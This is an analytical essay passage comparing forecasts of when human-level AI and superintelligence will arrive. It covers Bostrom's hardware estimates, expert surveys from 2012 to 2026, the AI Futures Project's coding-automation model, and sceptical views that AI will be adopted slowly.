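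The hardware arrived on time. By October 2005, when Bostrom added his third postscript, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and passed Moravec's figure. Speed had doubled 7.4 times in just under eight years, or once every 12.6 months, which is close to the faster of Bostrom's two rates. Growth then slowed somewhat. On the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test, the American machine Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and the Japanese machine Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Both years fall between Bostrom's 2015 and 2024, although an arithmetic operation in that test isn't quite the same as one in his estimate of the brain.

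Bostrom was too optimistic only when he relied on a manufacturer's plans. In a postscript of August 2000, he wrote that progress was faster than expected, because IBM was designing a machine that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached about a quarter of that speed.

### Why the hardware did not fix the date

AI researchers need time on a powerful enough computer before they can make use of it, and Bostrom allowed up to ten years for them to get it. Adding the full ten years to his latest hardware date gives 2034, close to the end of the "first third" of the century that he mentioned in his abstract.

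Researchers also have to know what to run on the machine. Bostrom expected them to learn this from the brain, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would reveal enough of its basic principles in about fifteen years, by 2012. He was optimistic because evolution seems to have built little specialised knowledge into the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most high-level thinking. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process sight. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one general learning method can produce such different skills, programmers might need to discover only that method and a suitable starting structure.

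Today's language models give this argument some support, since they learn most of their skills from data. But Bostrom misjudged which method would work. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, worked well for up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he looked to more brainlike forms of learning instead. Engineers have since used backpropagation to train networks with billions of connections. The software came largely from improving a method that already existed in 1998, rather than from the neuroscience for which he had allowed fifteen years.

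Even the hardware requirement was less certain than it looks in the table. The two estimates of the brain's power differ by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, which moves the date by 10 to 15 years. In 2005 Bostrom added a third estimate, based on the Blue Brain project run by IBM and a Swiss research institute. The project planned to simulate neurons in much more detail, and doing this for a whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times Moravec's figure. At Bostrom's growth rates, computers would need 18 to 26 years to get from Moravec's figure to this one.

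The lower estimate also involves a circularity. To need only 10¹⁴ operations per second, programmers would have to replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something much simpler that behaves the same way. Bostrom admitted that they might learn how to do this only after building a whole artificial brain without this simplification. The upper estimate needed Moore's law to hold until 2015 or 2024, but he considered it a reliable guide only until about 2012.

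Bostrom distinguished the date when the hardware would be ready from the date when AI would arrive. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he repeated the calculation with a more cautious doubling time of two years and still expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate before 2019. He wrote that the exact numbers didn't matter much, because the hardware would almost certainly exist well before 2050, and that it was harder to say how long the software would take. He thought this uncertainty was just as much a problem for people who were confident that AI would not be built.

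In his postscript of March 2008, Bostrom gave superintelligence "less than a 50% probability" of arriving by 2033. He knew of no major breakthrough in general AI at the time. His hardware forecast was on schedule, so he evidently gave it only limited weight in judging the date. A hardware estimate can suggest when human-level AI first becomes a serious possibility, but a forecaster needs other evidence for the years after that.

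### Müller and Bostrom's survey

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts the same questions. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of its members were critical of bold claims. The second had attended two conferences on AGI and was committed to AGI as a research goal. The third consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth of the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

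Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of reaching that level. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
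|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The bottom row became the best-known result, but people from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and strongly affected it. They account for much of the confidence that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. The most cited authors gave that only a 50% chance, and their median date for human-level AI was ten years later than the overall one. In the AGI group, 46% listed whole brain emulation among the kinds of research that would contribute most to human-level AI, while none of the most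 cited authors did.

All the dates assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents were in effect asked to take c, the first section's symbol for the chance that development doesn't stop, as 100%. An overall forecast has to allow separately for catastrophes.

Respondents could also answer "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians. This hardly matters for the 50% date, because only seven people (4%) answered "never", but 28 did for the 90% date. If we count those 28 answers as infinitely late dates, the median moves from the middle of the dated answers to about 60% of the way through them, so it would be somewhat later than 2075. The means, which also exclude "never", are much later than the medians, at 2081 for the 50% date and 2183 for the 90% date. A few very distant dates can produce this difference, since the form accepted any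 year up to 5000.

People who think the subject is confused are unlikely to answer a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 people who hadn't answered, got three more replies, and found no sign in them that the missing experts expected later dates. Three replies are far too few to settle this, and the people who still refused after a personal appeal may differ most from those who answered.

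Earlier polls gave very different results. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of 123 people said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a higher standard than doing most professions, and it may include emotion or consciousness. The audience differed too. The share answering "never" fell from 41% to 4% in six years, which is too large a drop to read as experts changing their minds, so the results depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked.

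Müller and Bostrom said that they aimed to measure opinion and that the results were not well-founded predictions. They knew that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever people make them, and their survey's median date, 2040, was about 27 years away. The 10% date, 2022, has passed, but that tells us little, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening by a certain date should expect it not to happen by then.

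### Hanson's extrapolation from past progress

When the economist Robin Hanson met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He chose this question because he thought researchers know much more about what has happened in their own specialty than about the future of AI as a whole. He reported in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* that a typical answer was 5 to 10%, and that most researchers had noticed no acceleration.

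If twenty years of work covers 5 to 10% of the distance to human level, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. Hanson therefore expected a typical subfield to take that long at past rates. Human-level AI in general could take longer still, because it would need most of the subfields.

This method avoids the temptation to name a date that sounds reasonable, but Hanson's sample was small and informal. A researcher can compare today's speech recognition with that of twenty years ago, but to call the difference 10% of the distance to human level, she also has to know how much remains, and nobody knew that. The method also treats subfields as separate projects, although a general advance in training neural networks can improve vision, translation and game playing at once.

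The assumption of a constant rate matters most. Suppose a subfield covered 10% of the distance in the past twenty years. At the same pace, it needs another 180 years. If its pace doubles in each following twenty-year period, it covers 20% in the first period, 40% in the second, and the remaining 30% in just under eight more years, for a total of about 48 years. Two experts who agree about past progress could therefore differ by more than a century about the date.

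### The surveys of 2016 to 2023

Larger surveys of AI researchers followed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest of the series in October 2023, and its results showed how sensitive the answers were to how the questions were worded.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports survey replies from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted.

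Most of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to do most professions at least as well as a typical human. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, again assuming that science continues without major disruption. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

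The 2047 date, though often called a median, is the year in which the researchers' average forecast reaches 50%, not the middle of their individual answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, then averaged the curves. The resulting date can differ from the middle researcher's. For example, if two researchers see a 60% chance by 2040 and a third sees none, the middle researcher expects AI before 2040, but the average chance by then is only 40%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

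The fitted curves are gamma distributions, which always approach 100%. A researcher who thinks there is a real chance that machines will never reach human level therefore gets a curve that shows a very long wait. So we can learn something from the survey about when researchers expect human-level AI, but very little about p, the probability that it will ever come.

The 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs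 may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

The wording of the question about tasks also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, which makes the published date of 2047 partly a compromise between the two.

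Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date if the wording stays the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey in the series, which received 352 replies in 2016.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks barely moved for six years. A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Then, in little more than one year, the date for tasks came forward by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48. The 2023 survey included researchers from four additional venues, but those from the original two held very similar views, so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift. The obvious explanation is the release of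 ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2023 survey and the one before it.

It is less clear whether researchers learned that much about the distant future in a year. The surveys also asked about specific achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and for the 32 that appeared in both years, the expected date became only one year earlier on average. Some difference is natural because most of these achievements were expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to move. But the wait for machines that can do every task shrank by about a third, which looks partly like a change in researchers' mood.

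Most of the 2023 respondents said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, which contradicts what Hanson's contacts had told him about acceleration. The median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so this is evidence about a short and unusually busy period. Still, it removes the main support for extrapolating at a constant rate. The respondents also thought that slower falls in the cost of computing would have held AI back most over the previous decade, but that less data, money, research effort or algorithmic progress would each have held it back substantially too.

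Their views on the step to superintelligence resembled those in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them at every task, and 60% within thirty years. The two-year figure had also been 10% in 2016 and 2022, so the new language models did not change expectations of a rapid takeoff, even if they changed people's dates.

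Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. The concerns were mainly about the questions on human extinction, but a low response rate could distort the dates too. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject to avoid attracting people with strong views, paid $50 for each response, and found no sign of a large bias. They are more worried about whether AI researchers can forecast at all. Experts in many fields forecast poorly, and the answers varied with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion.

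Some of the respondents' forecasts have already failed. The combined forecast gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050, but AI systems had already solved long-standing problems by 2026. When asked which occupations machines would automate last, respondents named computing and mathematical jobs more often than any other kind. They expected progress in these areas too late, unlike the pioneers of the 1960s, who expected progress too soon. These errors don't show that 2047 is too late by a similar margin, because a machine that can prove theorems may still be unable to do other jobs, such as wiring a house.

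### The expert panel of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the newest large survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their answers, so they probably gave the questions more thought than people do in a typical poll.

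Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel considered a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as the human. This definition requires more skill than Bostrom's typical human has, but it leaves out physical work.

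The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if the panel reaches agreement this century. To get the overall chance by a given year, we multiply the chance that assumes agreement by 80%.

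| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%. That is halfway between the last two rows, which puts the date at about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless summarised the result as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050. The forecasts are also for when experts agree that AGI has arrived, which could be some years after the system is built if they argue about whether it qualifies.

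These dates are much later than the individual forecasts of the same year, and one of the panel's shorter-range answers suggests that it may have been too cautious. METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, with panelists still answering and more than seven months of the year left, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

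## Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The median expert on the 2026 panel expected AGI in 2050, while some of the best-known individual forecasters of that year expected something more powerful in 2027. The dates differ partly because the forecasts are for different events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view that superintelligence is imminent into three claims: that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept both and reject the third.

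### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. It became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers read the title as a firm prediction. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In one of Kokotajlo's forecasts from early 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after about 2050.

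The group forecasts three milestones. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also calls this third milestone AGI, though it is much more than human-level AI as Bostrom defines it.

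The model, published at the end of December 2025, starts with coding. It uses METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. To forecast a date, a forecaster also has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers.

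In early 2026 Kokotajlo set the required time horizon at tasks that take a person one year, completed with 80% success, and assumed a doubling time of four months. In April the best system reached 3 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that leaves log₂(2,000/3) = 9.4 doublings, which would take a little over three years, until mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, so he evidently expected the doublings to speed up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about this, and say that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be.

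For that reason, the August update added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that

months until an automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI can replace the engineers, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers.

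| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | early 2030 |

The uplift of 4 is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in April, while 1.04 and 1.2 are the ends of the range a METR study found. METR thought its figures were too low, because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Although the estimates range from AI making engineers 4% faster to making them four times as fast, the difference moves the date by less than three years. A bigger worry is that the formula doesn't allow for the chance that growth might slow down before AI can do the last and hardest coding tasks.

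Automating coding doesn't automate research, so in the model's second stage AI acquires research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimate that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as a typical researcher's. In the third stage, AI with better taste speeds up the development of its successors. Whether this process accelerates or fades depends on how fast new discoveries get harder, as in Davidson's calculations.

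### How the group's dates moved

During 2025 Kokotajlo's dates moved later. In April his median for AGI was 2028, in August it was the end of 2029, in November it was around 2030, and in January 2026 it was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Later in 2026 he returned to earlier dates.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
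|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the second row. New models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Anthropic's coding tool had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

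In August the forecasters still disagreed widely about the later dates. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Eli Lifland by October 2070. Lifland sets his dates later than the model's because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of data could slow AI progress. He did the same with the group's previous model, and by 2026 his later date looked more accurate.

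In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the pace had doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They converted this to a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times, roughly 2^0.8. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, which converts to between 1.2 and 2.4 times from AI.

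The group checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median was February 2027.

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rest on data from the same company. The February date is the least convincing. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the runs that match such a speed-up therefore selects the most extreme assumptions. A result the model rated so unlikely is a reason to expect AI sooner, but also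 to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

Like Bostrom's claim, the group's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. Someone who thinks such a slowdown is fairly likely should give a later date, even if they accept everything else in the forecast.

### Other forecasts of superintelligence within a few years

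Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

He was impressed by METR's findings and by Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Progress in mathematics influenced him more. AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful new questions, but he thinks this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely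 for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company is happy with any change that makes training cheaper or the model better, even if nobody can explain why it works.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks the early stages of the singularity have already begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, bases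 this on AI that has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes without human help.

Some people who expect rapid progress are still less confident than the AI Futures Project. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave a little under 30% to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, about twice its author's previous figure, and admitted that his guesses were unstable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of November's revisions but suspects that many people were catching up on evidence they should have taken into account months before. If he is right, we can't infer much about the amount of new evidence from how many people changed their minds that month. Many of them were reacting to the same METR report,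 so their forecasts don't independently confirm one another.

### Erdil and Ord

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is often cited for his long timelines, but they have also shortened. His median for the full automation of remote work used to be 2045. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

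Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone can sustain the explosion. Erdil doubts that AI working with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could keep finding improvements for long enough to make, say, ten years of progress in six months. He thinks it's possible, but that the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated, perhaps in 2027, and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn, to disappear quickly after that.

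If an intelligence explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil gives full automation about a 10% chance per year until the end of 2028. After that, a chance of only about 4% per year is enough to reach his 50% by the end of 2040. So he expects human-level AI either quite soon, through a feedback loop, or considerably later, through slower growth in chips and data.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. These figures imply a chance of roughly 6 or 7% a year in the early and middle 2030s, but less than 2% a year, on average, between 2038 and the end of the range.

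Ord's main reason for such a wide range is that well-informed people still disagree. In early 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, two decades before Erdil's date at the time. Ord argues that anyone who makes a narrow forecast must be nearly sure that many equally capable people have misread the evidence. Forecasters also usually have wide ranges, even when newspapers quote them as naming one year. Ord thinks this uncertainty should change how people plan.

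Disagreement is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't determine how much weight each view deserves. The November evidence might justify moving some of Ord's probability to earlier years while keeping his range wide. His 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a century away is hard to test, but he may be right to keep it simply because people have so often been surprised.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

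What counts as a long timeline has changed. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, and that many people with long timelines now say the same. Half of the experts on the 2026 panel still gave median dates for AGI of 2050 or later, even assuming that it comes this century, but well-known authors who defend such a date in public are hard to find. The most prominent sceptics either think, like Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij and colleagues, that human-level AI is impossible or impracticable, or argue that the date of its invention is the wrong thing to forecast.

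The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the last view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. These technologies changed almost everything, but over decades and as tools that people controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might suddenly become superintelligent.

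In their argument about speed, they separate three processes: researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. Progress can be very fast in the first and slow in the other two. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In medicine or transport, where mistakes can kill, a product needs long testing in real conditions, and regulators rightly insist on it. Professionals learn much of their job only through experience, as Ord's brilliant graduate would have to. On this view, a machine that passes every examination for lawyers may still be far from able to do a lawyer's job, and the economy may take decades to absorb even very capable AI.

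Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, kept to this position after another year of rapid progress. He thinks the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had warned supporters not to treat a disappointing new model as proof of the thesis, which is not mainly about how clever the next model will be.

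The argument is strong against Williams's third claim, that transformation will follow very soon after superintelligence, but weaker against the first. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade cautious customers or wait for regulators, because it invents the method, builds the product and uses it itself. So someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and law firms and still expect an automated AI researcher in 2028. It is harder to say whether that researcher could then build an AI that is a good lawyer without years of practice.

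In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he had largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but became uncomfortable with how people used them. The findings concern the automation of AI research and contain no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything, which might depend on collecting data in fields outside AI. People with long timelines mostly doubt this second step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds about it. Tadepalli also suspects that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments. If so, AI itself contributed less than the AI Futures Project assumes.

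Tadepalli is right that the report can't settle the second step, but it still makes superintelligence in 2027 more likely for anyone who gives that step a reasonable chance. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that an automated AI researcher would arrive in 2027 and, if one did, a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within the year. If the report raises the first figure to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of superintelligence in 2027 rises from 3% to 12%.

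### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year of November 2026 | Current pace of AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Reported pace inside AI companies |
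| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Faster AI research |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Not stated |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Mathematics and faster AI research |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% range of 3 to 100 years | Lasting disagreement among experts |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Limits of chips and data |
| Expert panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 | Varies by expert |
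| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation of the economy | Decades | Slow adoption |

The events in the table aren't listed in order of difficulty, so the dates don't form a single scale. The AI Futures Project disagrees with the expert panel, because it expects a more capable system than the panel does and expects it more than twenty years sooner. But Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if Hassabis is right about AGI.

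### Bostrom's remarks since 2025

Bostrom has also begun to speak as though AI may be close. In 2025 he said that one could not confidently rule out its arrival within a year or two. In 2026 he described superintelligence as presumably "not very far off".

Neither remark comes with a probability. The first is quite weak, because even someone who gives an event a 5% chance of happening within two years can't confidently exclude it. It only adds a near date to the wide range he gave in 2014. In the second, he goes further and says where he thinks most of the probability lies, which he had no strong opinion about in 2014. His estimate is still vague, since "not very far off" could mean five years or twenty-five.

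The change makes his view easier to test than it was in 2014. Suppose someone now gives superintelligence a 90% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, an 80% chance of arriving within twenty years. If twenty years pass without it, they should lower the 90% to about 64%.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what those leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

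| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks completed with 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
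| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most but gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. On other measures, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

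These errors are less independent than they look in a list. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. A single misjudgement like this makes a forecaster too slow on almost every test. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected it at the end of 2025, so we can't assume that today's forecasts are too slow by the same amount.

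High benchmark scores also don't translate directly into an arrival date. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people can have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, and this is a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland. Someone with this view can be surprised by every score in the table and still have little reason to change their date. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which is also what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

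Prominent public predictions give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks them, and by August four of the five it had settled were wrong. The wrong ones included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't show how often AI forecasts are wrong in general. But they fit Todd's finding about company leaders, and they suggest that AI passes hard tests sooner than people expect but takes longer than they expect to do a whole job.

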